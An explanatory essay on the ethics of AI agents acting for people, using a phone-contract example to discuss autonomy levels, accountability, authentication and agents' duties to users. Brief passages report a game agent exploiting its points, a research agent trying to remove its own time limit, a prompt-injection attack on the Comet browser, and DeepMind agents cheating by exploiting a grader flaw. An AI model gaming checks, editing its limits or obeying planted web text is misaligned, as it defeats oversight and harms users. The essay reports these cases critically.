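# The ethics of AI agents that act for people: accountability, identity and verification

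## What does it mean for an AI agent to act on someone's behalf?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as clicking, buying or writing, with little step-by-step direction. People use agents to shop, book travel, negotiate and send messages, so agents often deal with shops, banks and strangers who did not choose to deal with software. The ethics of AI agents concerns who is accountable for what they do, what they must tell others about themselves and the people behind them, and how others can check this information.

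AI agent products are new. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which orders groceries and reserves restaurant tables by typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) treats that release as a turning point, after which AI models could act as well as produce content. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents thirty prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Twenty-four of them had launched, or gained major new powers to act, within the previous two years. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes a possible shift among consumers from using tools to delegating outcomes. On 30 October 2026 the CMA and three other UK regulators published a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal AI agents.

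### How an agent works

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a lot of text to predict what text comes next. The model can only write, so developers add ordinary software, called scaffolding, that gives the model a description of its surroundings (a web page, an inbox, the user's request) and carries out the actions the model writes down. Together, the model and scaffolding must be able to plan, use tools such as web services and other apps, and remember earlier actions and their results, according to *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which four UK regulators work together.

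*We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling, Manzini and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "get me a better mobile phone contract". The scaffolding gives the model the request and a list of available tools. The model writes that the next action is to open a price-comparison site. The scaffolding opens the site and returns the contents of the page, and the model picks another action, such as sorting the offers by price or looking up the user's data usage for last month. The cycle repeats until the model marks the task complete or something stops it. To finish the job, the agent must compare the offers, choose one, authorise the switch, cancel the old contract, and pay any cancellation fee from the user's bank account.

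A chatbot given the same request would suggest some tariffs and leave the rest to the user. Adding a search function would not make it an agent, because, as the DRCF points out, many assistants can look things up. An agent uses what it finds to choose a further action, and then takes that action. A browser that fills in a form acts in a small way, but it follows a prewritten rule to copy a stored name and address into a page the user opened, and the user presses the button. The CMA draws a similar line between older automation, which follows predefined rules, and agents, which may judge from context when to act and when to ask first. Not even the developer can list in advance every page the phone-contract agent will open.

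The boundary of what counts as an AI agent is still unclear, so Staufer and colleagues used a working threshold for their index. They included only systems that could make at least three tool calls unaided, choose their own tools, and change things on a computer as well as read them.

### The parties, and the several makers of one agent

The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for, in this case the phone customer. Lawyers have long used "principal" and "agent" more narrowly, for two persons who agree that one will act for the other. The developer is the company that builds the AI model or the agent product. The deployer is whoever puts the agent to work. That may be a bill-saving service that runs an agent for its subscribers, or the customer herself, if she opens a general-purpose agent on her laptop and types the request. Third parties are everyone else the agent deals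 with or affects, such as the comparison site, the two phone companies and the bank.

These roles depend on the situation. If the old phone company uses its own agent to handle cancellation calls, the company is that agent's principal and the customer is the third party. Agents also pass work to one another. The DRCF describes a travel system in which a supervising agent waits for accommodation-booking agents to finish before it starts the flight-booking agents. Each handover of a task, with limited authority to carry it out, is a delegation, as was the customer's first request.

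The "developer" of an agent is often several companies. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined ran on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. HubSpot, a business-software company, sells an agent product called Breeze that uses OpenAI's models, and HubSpot's customers configure the agents by filling in templates. Twenty of the thirty agents in the study supported the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Even OpenAI, which makes both the model behind ChatGPT Agent and the software around it, has limited control over what happens inside an external tool.

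One firm may have trained the phone customer's model, a second may sell her the bill-saving app, and a third may supply the link to her bank. If the cancellation fee goes to the wrong account, each can blame the others. The DRCF calls this the "many hands problem". It arises partly because each firm's knowledge is limited. Staufer and colleagues observe that, with products like Breeze, the platform cannot foresee every use and the business that deploys the agent cannot inspect the model underneath. Testing the model's safety alone therefore reveals little about the finished agent. Gabriel and colleagues add that the developer is always part of the relationship between a user and an agent, and that its aims may not match the user's.

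### Five levels of autonomy

The customer's involvement varies a great deal. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) sort agents by the role left to the user. They define autonomy as how far the developer has designed the agent to run without its user. Their levels apply to the phone contract as follows.

| Level | The user's role | What the user does and controls | In the phone-contract example |
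|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Makes the plan and directs the work; the agent helps on request | The customer browses tariffs and asks the agent to summarise one |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work; can edit the agent's output or take over at any time | The agent gathers offers while the customer checks her data use; she handles the checkout |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives preferences and feedback; can pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take over | The agent runs the search and asks whether coverage matters more than price |
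| 4 | Approver | Supplies passwords, clears obstacles and signs off consequential actions | The agent picks a contract and waits for a yes before it switches |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log; can only shut the agent down | The customer finds out about her new contract afterwards |

The change from level 3 to level 4 is bigger than it looks on the screen. At level 3 the agent asks the customer what she wants from a contract, while at level 4 it picks one and asks her to approve it. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers stop reading and click yes. They also doubt that an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval.

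They mainly argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every click, and can let an agent whose only tool is a calculator run all day unsupervised. So a company whose agent switches contracts without asking cannot blame the technology for becoming that autonomous, because the company could have made the agent ask first.

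Feng and colleagues' proposed test of autonomy fits the claim less well. An evaluator first runs the agent alone on a set of tasks. If the agent falls short of a chosen success rate, the evaluator adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it passes. The amount of help it needed determines its level of autonomy. But an agent built to run alone that does the job badly would get a low level, even if it could switch a customer's contract without asking anyone.

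Staufer and colleagues applied the scale to real products. Chat assistants were mostly at levels 1 to 3, and browser agents at 4 and 5. ChatGPT Agent ranged from 2 to 4 and asked for approval at steps such as checkout. Comet, Perplexity's browser, carried on by itself once started. Because one chat window can cover several levels, a user may not notice when a question has turned into an instruction to buy.

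In March 2026, the DRCF placed most deployments at the lower to middle end of the range and considered the top still largely theoretical. Part of the disagreement is over vocabulary. The DRCF names its levels after the software, so its "operator" is an agent that completes a bounded job from end to end, while Feng and colleagues use "operator" for the person who directs the work. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares further scales, including one that reserves the word "agent" for fully autonomous systems, which would exclude most products sold as agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts Feng and colleagues' user-based scale to grade the risk of agents that companies build for themselves.

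### Where the phone contract can go wrong

An agent can misread what a person wants. A customer who asks for a "better" phone contract might mean a cheaper one, one with more data, or one that gives them a signal in their kitchen. If the agent guesses wrong, the customer is stuck with the result for the length of the contract. Kolt gives the example of an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform. This instruction leaves open which methods are off limits, when the agent must report back, and whether it may hand parts of the job to others.

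When comparing offers, the agent may see only some of the market, or favour a company that pays its maker a commission; the CMA lists both risks for this kind of shopping agent. The customer then overpays, and a rival with a better offer loses a sale. Staufer and colleagues also report that in 2025 security researchers found that Comet could take malicious text on a web page as a command, an attack known as prompt injection. A sentence planted on a comparison page might change which contract the agent chooses or get it to reveal the customer's account details.

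The DRCF warns that an agent can accept terms, start a payment and share personal data almost at once, without the user considering each step as a separate decision. If an agent switches a customer to a new provider and she disowns the contract the next day, both she and the provider, which opened the account in good faith, face a dispute.

An agent can also make mistakes when it cancels a service. According to *Switching mobile phone provider*, guidance from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, a customer can text "PAC" to one number for a code that transfers her phone number to the new provider, or "STAC" to another for a code that lets her switch without keeping it. An agent that requests the wrong code can lose her a number she has had for years. If she is still in contract, she may also owe an early termination charge. Customers with several numbers on one account, such as a family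 package, must request the code by phone or on the provider's website, and an agent that picks the wrong line would cut off a relative who hadn't asked to switch. Ofcom says that providers must compensate customers when a switch goes wrong, but it is much less clear that this would help someone whose own agent requested the wrong code. The agent can also get the last step, payment, wrong by paying twice or drawing on an account with too little in it, and the customer initially bears the cost.

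A third party may also object to a switch that goes as the customer wished. In late 2025 the US carrier T-Mobile introduced Easy Switch, a tool that uses AI to recommend a plan to customers of its rivals AT&T and Verizon. The original version had customers log in to their existing accounts through T-Mobile's app. AT&T sued, alleging that the tool harvested data from its systems. RCR Wireless (2025) reported that AT&T also accused T-Mobile of repeatedly evading its attempts to block the tool. T-Mobile removed the login feature for AT&T accounts before the official launch and maintained that the case had no legal grounds. According to PhoneArena's *AT&T clinches win against T-Mobile, but customers may side with the latter*, a court has since ordered T-Mobile not to use the tool on AT&T's servers.

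### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Suppose the agent did request the wrong code and the customer has lost her number. "Who is responsible?" can then mean several things.

Someone is morally responsible for an act if it is appropriate to praise or blame them for it. If a product manager at the bill-saving service knew that the agent often confused the two codes and released it anyway, the manager deserves blame.

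Accountability means having to explain an act and bear its consequences. The service has to open its records, tell the customer what its agent did and accept the consequences, even if everyone who worked there took reasonable care.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm or put it right. If a court orders the service to compensate the customer for her lost number, the service is liable.

The manager may deserve blame and personally owe nothing in law, and the service may owe compensation though nobody in it did anything blameworthy.

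### Identity, authentication and authorization

The old phone company, by contrast, has received a request to end a contract and must decide whether to comply.

Identity is who or what a party is: in this case, a particular agent product acting for a particular customer.

Authentication means checking that an agent or person is who they say they are. ChatGPT Agent digitally signs each request it sends to a website, and the phone company could check that signature against a key OpenAI publishes. Staufer and colleagues studied thirty agents and found no other that did this.

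Authorization is permission to do a particular thing, and the check that the permission was given. The phone company needs to know that the customer allowed this agent to cancel her contract, not just to read her bill.

A valid signature would show that the request came from ChatGPT Agent, but not whether the customer had agreed to cancel. If an agent logs in with the customer's own password, the phone company is in an even worse position, because its systems register only the customer and accept whatever her account permits.

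## What does the 2025 Google DeepMind analysis argue?

The phone-contract example comes from *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, a three-page opinion article that the journal *Nature* published on 7 August 2025. It reports no new experiment. All four authors held posts at Google, but only two worked at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Iason Gabriel was a senior staff research scientist there and Arianna Manzini a senior research scientist, both in London. Geoff Keeling, a staff research scientist in London, and James Evans, a visiting faculty member in Chicago, belonged to another Google group, the Paradigms of Intelligence Team. Evans was also a professor at the University of Chicago and the Santa Fe Institute.

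The analysis first argues that once agents are in public use, it should be clear who answers for them and what follows from their errors. Its one legal example is a case in which a tribunal made Air Canada honor a discount its chatbot had wrongly offered. The rest is mostly about how agents go wrong, what they may do to the people who come to rely on them, and what developers should do about both.

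### Instructions misread or taken too literally

An AI agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game, learned to crash repeatedly into objects that gave points, because this scored more than finishing the race. This is harmless in a game, but the analysis predicts that the same fault will harm people once agents can send email and buy things. In its hypothetical example, a lawyer asks an AI assistant to send a legal brief round for comments. The assistant misses that the brief is only for the in-house team and shares it more widely, which breaches privacy.

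The assistant could have asked before sending the email. Agents that ask about everything save their users very little work, but if they never ask, they will eventually make a serious mistake. The analysis doesn't specify how to balance saving work against preventing mistakes. It recommends that agents check in before high-stakes decisions, that developers keep logs of what agents do, and that users have some means of redress. In the lawyer's case, a log would show afterwards who had received the brief, but only a check-in could have kept it inside the firm. The assistant would first have had to recognise that sending the email was a high-stakes decision, and Feng and colleagues doubted that agents can reliably do that.

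The other example is an AI research assistant that was given a strict time limit and tried to rewrite the code to remove the limit instead of completing the task. The lawyer's assistant was missing a piece of context, whereas this agent tried to change a rule that its makers had set. A time limit offers little protection if the agent can edit the code that sets it. The analysis warns that agents with expert coding ability will find dangerous shortcuts that developers could not anticipate, and may even deceive the people running the experiments.

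The analysis suggests some technical remedies. Developers can ask people which responses they prefer and train the model to give responses like those. Researchers can study the computations inside a model, a field called mechanistic interpretability, to catch deception as it happens. Developers can also add guard rails that stop a problematic sequence of actions. The analysis acknowledges that none of these remedies deals with people who set out to do harm, and it predicts that agents will make scams more convincing by imitating real people with cloned voices and deepfake video.

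For oversight, the analysis proposes as a "plausible starting point" that an agent should not be permitted to do anything that would be illegal for its human user. If the phone customer may not open an account in her neighbour's name, her agent may not either. This rule has the advantage of relying on existing law, but it leaves a lot out. In one example from the analysis, an anxious user describes worrying symptoms to an assistant. General health information would help, but a tailored diagnosis could do harm, because the system misses subtle signals that a clinician would pick up. No law stops the user from guessing at her own diagnosis, so the rule would not stop the agent from guessing for her. The analysis calls for updated regulation for such cases. The rule also doesn't settle who should be held accountable for an agent that breaks it.

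### Four conditions for a good relationship

In 2023 the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, restricted erotic role play and changed the underlying model. Many users were reportedly devastated, and one compared the change to a partner being "lobotomized". Gabriel, Keeling and Manzini expect attachments to deepen when companions can also act, for instance by buying a gift or "attending" a graduation through the user's smart glasses. An agent also influences which information and opportunities reach its user, so they consider giving users what they want in the short term too low a standard. They argue that relationships with agents should benefit the user, respect autonomy, show appropriate care and support long-term flourishing.

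The comment discusses these conditions in a paragraph or two. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) has a chapter on them that draws on medical ethics, virtue ethics and the ethics of care.

- **Benefit.** A relationship need not pay off every time. But if it never benefits the person, or its burdens consistently outweigh its benefits, there is a presumption against it.
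- **Autonomy.** People should act on motives of their own, free of undue pressure. As in medicine, consent counts only if the person is capable of giving it, nobody coerces them, and they know the relevant facts.
- **Care.** Someone who cares for another person is committed to meeting that person's needs, and has to understand their particular situation. Because one side depends on the other, there is a risk of exploitation.
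- **Flourishing.** The relationship should leave room for people to develop into who they want to be. The 2025 comment adds that agents should complement human relationships and not stand in for them.

An agent that moves the phone customer to a cheaper contract benefits her, but it fails to respect her autonomy if she never learns that the contract runs for two years.

The 2024 chapter presents the conditions as a minimum for ruling out inappropriate relationships, and leaves users to work out for themselves what a good one looks like. It also acknowledges that the comparison with human relationships may not hold, since an assistant may be incapable of reciprocity or mutual empathy.

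A harder problem is that the conditions can conflict. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) notes that human teachers sometimes override a pupil's immediate wishes for the pupil's long-term good, and asks whether an AI tutor or therapist should do the same. Doing so seems to support the user's flourishing but violate their autonomy, and the four conditions are not ranked. The AI's role might determine which condition takes priority, since people accept more interference from a tutor than from a shopping assistant. But Gabriel and colleagues observed in 2024 that users of a general-purpose assistant tend to blur these roles.

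The 2025 comment uses Ted Chiang's story "The Lifecycle of Software Objects" to show how a developer's own aims can hurt users. In the story, a company stops supporting the childlike AI agents it has sold, and the people who raised them struggle to keep them running. The comment concludes that developers should be open about how long a product will last and what its limits are, make their terms of service transparent, and let users take their data elsewhere. It also concludes that developers should acknowledge a duty of care to users who invest money or feelings in an agent.

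The four conditions and the duties all protect the user, but none protects the old phone company or a stranger who receives an agent's message. The 2024 chapter mentions that a relationship can be inappropriate because of its effects on outsiders, but does not explore the idea in depth.

### The three recommended steps

*We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* ends with three recommendations. The first is better evaluation. Developers mostly test models on static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. The paper calls for tests that resemble real use: trials in sandboxes, where an agent can do no outside damage, and red-teaming, in which testers attack the agent with malicious inputs. It also calls for long-term studies, including randomised controlled trials, of how months of living with an agent affect people. Such trials would produce evidence that benchmarks cannot, but by the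 end of a year-long trial the developer would probably have replaced the agent.

The analysis also argues that if agents are to take consequential actions, people's ability to "understand, explain and verify" what agents do must keep pace with what agents can do. At a minimum, developers should build guard rails and authorization protocols that limit malicious use, and release agents in stages, perhaps to trusted testers first. A secure permissions system might let the phone agent read tariffs freely but require a separate permission to cancel a contract. The analysis does not discuss how the old phone company would check that the customer had granted that permission.

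The last recommendation is for a world in which many agents interact. Developers and policymakers should look to technical standards that let agents work together, and possibly to "regulatory agents" that monitor other agents. The industry also needs ways to report incidents, share lessons from failures and certify agents as safe before deployment. These proposals are sensible, but each needs an institution to carry it out, and the comment does not describe those institutions. They would have to run the incident register, decide who may read it, set the pass mark for certification and answer for any certified agent that later does harm, such as emptying a bank account.

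The recommendations are addressed to developers, and the last one also to policymakers, but they hardly mention deployers. That omission looks more serious now than it did in August 2025. In March 2026 an opinion piece in Undark (2026) described OpenClaw, software that gives agents persistent memory and broad permissions, and that many people deploy without understanding the security implications. A trusted-tester programme at a large company does little about an agent someone has set up at home. The Undark piece also called for "new language and governance", and placed that duty on the people responsible for law, ethics and institutional design.

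### What the 2024 report had already worked out

Much of the comment condenses the 2024 report, which Google DeepMind released that April. The report had 57 authors, including Gabriel, Manzini and Keeling but not Evans, and ran to twenty chapters over some two hundred pages. Companies were then building such assistants but had generally not yet deployed them, according to Axios' *Google finds AI agents pose fresh ethical challenges*. The report describes its method as speculative ethics, informed by evidence, about technology that often did not exist yet, and its authors expected to miss some risks.

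Gabriel and colleagues mainly argued for a broader notion of alignment, the fit between what an AI system does and what people want from it. Discussions of alignment often consider only the system and its user, but they added the developer and society. They consider an assistant misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of these parties over another, judged by the laws, norms and ideals that suit the activity. A phone agent that steers customers towards whichever network pays its maker a commission favours the developer. An agent that floods the networks with fake enquiries to get its user a discount is also misaligned, even if the user is delighted, because it favours the user over everyone else.

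This gives third parties a claim that the four conditions don't. But much depends on what "disproportionately" means. The report says the principles for judging this should come from fair deliberation across society, and no such deliberation has settled how hard a shopping agent may bargain. Judging whether an agent serves its own user well is also difficult. Gabriel told Axios that an agent might give people advice they like rather than good advice, which leads to the question, "How do you know what is good for a person?"

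The report had also raised the concern about many agents interacting. In *The ethics of advanced AI assistants*, a summary on the company's website, Gabriel and Manzini (2024) imagined thousands of assistants trying to book the same service at once and crashing the system, even though each would be doing what its user wanted. The full report described other failures of this sort, such as assistants using credible threats to push third parties into bad deals, and feedback loops like those behind flash crashes in financial markets.

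The report went further than the comment on two matters, one of which was how to divide up the work of testing. It gave companies that build models the main responsibility for testing what the models can do, and companies that make products the main responsibility for testing how people interact with those products. Public bodies and outside experts are better placed to study effects on the economy or the environment. For example, if a cloud provider offers a model for educational use and a second company adapts it for students, the provider should test whether the model suits education, and the second company should test whether the finished assistant is safe in that setting.

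The report also recommended that assistants "always self-identify as AI and not masquerade as human". Someone who doesn't know they are dealing with a machine is less able to make their own decisions about the exchange.

### Who answers, and who is calling?

Suppose the lawyer's client sues over the leaked brief. The lawyer gave a vague instruction, the law firm deployed the assistant, one company built it and another may have trained the model. The 2025 comment raises the question of who is responsible early on but never divides responsibility among these parties. It calls for "mechanisms for redress" without saying who should provide it.

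It would be unfair to expect a liability regime from three pages whose stated purpose was to get more people working on the subject. Still, the 2025 analysis could have suggested a default, such as having the deployer compensate the victim first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault. Lack of space only partly explains the omission, since the 2024 report has twenty chapters, including ones on the environment, misinformation and economic impact, but none on liability. It sets out who should test an assistant, which helps prevent harm but is much less useful for deciding who pays afterwards.

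Lack of space is a better excuse for the comment's near-silence on how agents should identify themselves, because Gabriel, Manzini and Keeling had already endorsed a rule in the longer 2024 report. It is still odd that a comment warning about cloned voices and deepfakes leaves the rule out. The rule would also be of limited use to the old phone company, which would learn that the caller was an AI but not which product was calling, for whom, or with what permission. In the 2024 report, self-identification is discussed mainly as a protection for users, who usually know that they have switched on an assistant, and what an assistant should reveal to outsiders is left as an open research question. Other researchers at Google DeepMind have since addressed parts of the problem in a paper on personhood for AI and in work on delegation between agents.

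### Advice from inside a company that sells agents

Google has a commercial interest in AI agents. *Google DeepMind is worried about what happens when millions of agents start to interact* (Heaven, 2026) reports that agent-based tools were a centrepiece of Google I/O, the company's developer conference, in May 2026. In an article written before OpenAI released Operator, Scientific American quoted Gabriel as saying that agents could free people from mundane tasks to focus on "what truly matters", which it described as "big tech's sales pitch". The *Nature* comment names Salesforce and Nvidia as companies already selling agents and describes mishaps involving Air Canada and Replika, but it mentions no Google products.

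On the other hand, some of the 2025 analysis is inconvenient for Google, its authors' employer. It states that a developer's goals may conflict with those of its users, and it recommends long trials and certification before deployment. Both would take Google time and money, though certification might cost a small rival relatively more. The 2024 report warned that commercial pressure could lead developers to satisfy users' short-term preferences in order to "create a winning product".

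Readers can judge the arguments on their merits, whoever pays the authors, but the omissions deserve more suspicion. Neither publication answers the question of how to divide the cost of an agent's mistakes, which is where a company like Google has the most money at stake. That doesn't show that anyone held back, but it is a good reason to look for the answer in work by people with less money at stake.

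### From single agents to millions

The company has since put money into the last of the three recommendations. In June 2026 Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a call for research proposals worth up to $10 million, with the philanthropic foundation Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, the UK government's research agency ARIA, and Google.org, the company's charitable arm. The call covers realistic test environments, the behaviour of large networks of agents, and ways to monitor agents already in use. It also covers stress tests of the protocols agents use to establish identity, reputation and commitments, which the *Nature* comment had barely discussed.

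Rohin Shah, who directs Google DeepMind's research on the safety of advanced AI, told Heaven that the safety of interacting agents had yet to become a proper research field. He thought agents would be numerous enough across the economy for the risks to become a concern within a few more months, which is very little time to establish a field. Grants run for one or two years, and applicants were not due to hear the results until autumn 2026. The largest grants are $1 million each, so the fund would cover ten of them. Heaven notes that the total is far smaller than the budgets of Google DeepMind's own research teams.

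The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* is a funding call for research on agents that belong to different principals and meet on shared infrastructure, where they might collude, come into conflict or destabilise one another. Most groups of agents today work for a single principal, like the travel system in which one supervising agent directs the others. The call excludes research aimed at advocating particular policies or legislation, so it is unlikely to produce a proposal for who should pay when two strangers' agents jointly cause a loss.

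Others have made similar arguments. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that AI with general human-level abilities may arrive as a society of agents rather than a single mind, and that people must learn to govern such societies. Bratton belongs to the same Google team as Keeling and Evans, and the other two co-authored the 2024 report. Bariach (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, an essay written with Harry Law, argues that making each model well-behaved is not enough, because safety will also depend on the world that agents share.

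An experiment at Google DeepMind suggests what problems "regulatory agents" would face. Constantin (2026) reports in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that researchers told 100 agents running on the company's Gemini model to work on 71 mathematical conjectures without cheating. One agent found a flaw in the program that graded the answers, and the trick spread in 27 minutes. 14% of the agents cheated, while about a quarter reported the cheating. So agents can pick up misconduct from one another quickly, and some will report it even though they are not a separate police force. But a single laboratory ran all 100 agents and was plainly responsible for acting on the reports. If the phone customer's agent caught the network's agent cheating, it would be unclear whom to tell.

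## What does an agent owe the person it acts for?

A human broker who switched the phone customer's contract would owe her several duties. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, sets them out for the United States in its Restatement (Third) of Agency, and other common-law countries have similar rules. The broker must act loyally for her benefit, and so may not take a secret commission from one of the networks. The broker must also take the care that competent brokers normally take, follow her lawful instructions, and keep her informed, for instance by telling her that the cheap contract runs for two years.

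An AI agent can't owe the person it acts for anything in quite the way a human agent can, because nobody can sue it and it has no licence to lose. In practice, the question is what its developer and deployer should build it to do.

The duty of obedience applies fairly well to AI agents, because developers already train models to follow instructions. But a good human broker also works out what a vague instruction means, which an AI agent may fail to do. The duty of care applies too, once someone has chosen the standard. A human broker has to be about as good as other brokers, but an AI agent might have to match a human broker, other AI agents, or only the customer doing the job herself.

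To keep the person it acts for informed, an agent needs to pick out what matters to her, as a broker would, such as the fee she is about to pay and the networks nobody has checked. Software can easily record every page it opens, but she would learn almost nothing from a log of four hundred page loads.

Loyalty is the hardest duty to carry over from human agents to AI agents. The rule against secret commissions exists because brokers have interests of their own and may put them ahead of the client's. A shopping agent has no financial interests of its own, but the company that makes it does, and the customer can't see what that company earns from her choice.

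### Agents that answer to their users

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, classify intermediaries by whether they represent one side, as a lawyer does, or go between two, as a matchmaker does; whether they serve the people they deal with or themselves; and whether they only pass messages along or decide what the two sides can do. They class today's big online platforms, such as Amazon and Google, as go-betweens that serve themselves and set the terms on which buyers and sellers meet. They expect the first successful agents to work in the same way, and call them "platform agents".

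The maker of a platform agent could profit by steering users towards its own products, or those of sellers who buy advertising or share revenue, and users who had stopped shopping around would be unlikely to notice. Targeted advertising mostly relies on what works on average, and most people ignore most of it. But if an agent had handled someone's email and shopping for years, its maker could use those records to work out what would persuade that person. The agent would also be hard to leave, because a rival would have to start without those records.

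Kapoor and colleagues want developers to build "agent advocates" instead. An advocate would act only for its user and run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud. The phone customer's advocate would have no stake in which network she chose, and could block the comparison site's tracking. To make this possible, the paper calls for publicly funded AI models, computing power that platforms don't own, and competition rules that stop platforms from shutting advocates out. It also proposes shared technical standards, and clearinghouses that would check deals between agents for fraud and collusion and offer a remedy when something went wrong.

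The paper answers three sets of objections. The first is that platform agents may not be a problem, perhaps because agents will never be reliable enough for wide use. That reason now looks weak. A stronger one is that people may prefer a platform's agent because it is more convenient, as hundreds of millions already do with chatbots. Under the ordinary law of agency, a principal may consent to a conflict of interest, provided she knows the facts. A customer would therefore need to know that her agent's maker earns a £40 commission from one network and nothing from another before she could accept that conflict for the sake of convenience.

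Others object that advocates aren't feasible. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an AI agent is loyal, and a company that starts out on the user's side will face the same temptations as other companies once it needs revenue. Kapoor and colleagues reply that their proposed measures would help, and that agents make it easier for users to leave the big platforms. This doesn't really answer the point about temptation, since a small firm can take a commission as easily as a large one. Charging users a subscription would remove one reason to steer them, although a firm could collect both.

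The last objection is that advocates do nothing about fraudsters, or about harm that arises when many agents interact. The paper accepts this but calls advocates a Pareto improvement on platform agents, meaning some people gain and nobody loses. That is too generous, because platform companies would lose, and so might people who rely on free services funded by advertising.

*The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) argues that one system can't be both a user's trusted agent and a means of maximising a platform's profit. This is plausible as a claim about training, because if developers reward a model for advertising revenue, a more capable model will become better at raising it. But it seems too strong as a claim about business, since many human brokers live on commission and still serve their clients decently. Testing each agent would be more useful.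 An outsider could swap the commissions that two networks pay, leave everything else alone, and see whether the agent's recommendation changed.

### When should an agent ask first?

Even a perfectly loyal agent can misjudge what its principal wants, but every question uses up some of the time she was trying to save. A simple rule is to ask if

chance of error × loss if wrong > cost of interrupting.

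Suppose an interruption costs the phone customer £1 worth of attention. The figures below are invented, purely as an illustration.

| Step | Chance of error | Loss if wrong | Expected loss | Ask first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the offers by price | 20% | £0.50 | £0.10 | No |
| Pay a small fee from her usual account | 1% | £30 | £0.30 | No |
| Request the code that keeps her number | 0.5% | £400 | £2 | Yes |
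| Sign a two-year contract | 10% | £150 | £15 | Yes |

The agent is most likely to be wrong about how to sort the offers, but asking is least worthwhile there. It should ask before requesting the code, even though it is very unlikely to request the wrong one. For the two-year contract, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above about 0.7%, which is the £1 cost of asking divided by the £150 cost of a mistake.

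The rule is good at preventing pointless questions, but it leaves out a lot, including whether an act can be reversed. It treats a 0.5% chance of losing a £400 phone number as equivalent to a certain loss of £2, which the customer would barely notice. If the agent took that risk for a million customers, about five thousand would lose their numbers. The 0.5% is also the agent's own estimate, and the true figure could be 5%. Such an error matters less when the customer can undo the result, as with a badly sorted list, but she might never get her number back. It makes sense to require the agent to ask before any serious step that the customer can't reverse, however confident it is.

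The formula also counts only the customer's losses. If her number belongs to a family package and the agent cancels her brother's line by mistake, she may lose nothing herself. Adding his loss to the calculation would make the agent ask more often, but it would still ask only her. She might say yes without thinking, or because she's annoyed with him. When the loss falls on someone else, the agent may need that person's agreement, or a rule that the customer can't waive.

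And the formula assumes that a question prevents the error. Suppose she spots a mistake only some of the time. The benefit of asking is then

chance of error × loss if wrong × chance that she catches it.

If the customer reads carefully and catches half of all mistakes, a question about the two-year contract is worth £7.50 and costs £1. If the agent has already asked her twenty things that day and she now catches only one mistake in twenty, the question is worth 75p, less than it costs. By the formula, the agent should then stop asking, even though the contract is as risky as before. It would be better to drop most of the other twenty questions. The customer's attention is limited, and a developer that adds prompts mainly to protect itself uses up that attention for its own benefit.

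*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) tests a different safeguard. Its shopping agent is told to complete the purchase and not to "ping" the user unless truly necessary. A second, cheaper AI model checks the user's stated concern against the product information, but is not shown those instructions. If the information doesn't settle the concern, the software ensures that the agent can do no more than ask the user for confirmation. So if a user with a nut allergy wants a snack and the listing doesn't mention nuts, the agent would have to check with her before buying it. The design treats a general wish not to be interrupted as separate from permission to buy a particular product. It also avoids relying on the buying agent to judge its own mistakes, although the second model can be wrong too.

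### Approval and stop buttons in real products

Products on sale at the end of 2025 varied in how much oversight they gave the user. Of the thirty agents in Staufer and colleagues' index, three command-line agents required confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files. Four browser agents asked for confirmation only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Five products offered a "watch mode" in which the user can follow critical actions live. The index doesn't give a total for how many agents require approval, partly because many business platforms leave the choice to the customer. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, requires approval by default, but a business can set up agents that start automatically and run without it.

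A principal can dismiss a human broker at any time, and the equivalent for an agent is a stop button. Twenty of the thirty products had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n had no documented way to do so, even though they can run on their own. On some business platforms, customers could only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. A company that saw one agent sending out wrong invoices would have to stop its other agents too.

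These figures come from public documents, so a product may have a stop button that its maker never wrote about. They also don't measure how many users read what they approve, which matters at least as much as whether an approval prompt appears.

### Agents as shoppers

How much an agent needs to ask depends on how well it chooses, and researchers have begun to measure that. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market, mostly at Microsoft, in which AI agents stood in for both customers and businesses. In the larger version, 100 customers chose among 300 businesses. One set of trials used Mexican restaurants and another used building contractors. A customer might want a plate of flautas, outdoor seating and live music. Her agent had to search, question the restaurants' agents, compare their offers and pay. The researchers scored each purchase as

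gain = value × fit − price.

Fit was 1 if the order met every requirement and 0 if it missed any. The value was twice the average price of the dishes, so a customer who got everything she wanted at an average price gained as much as she paid.

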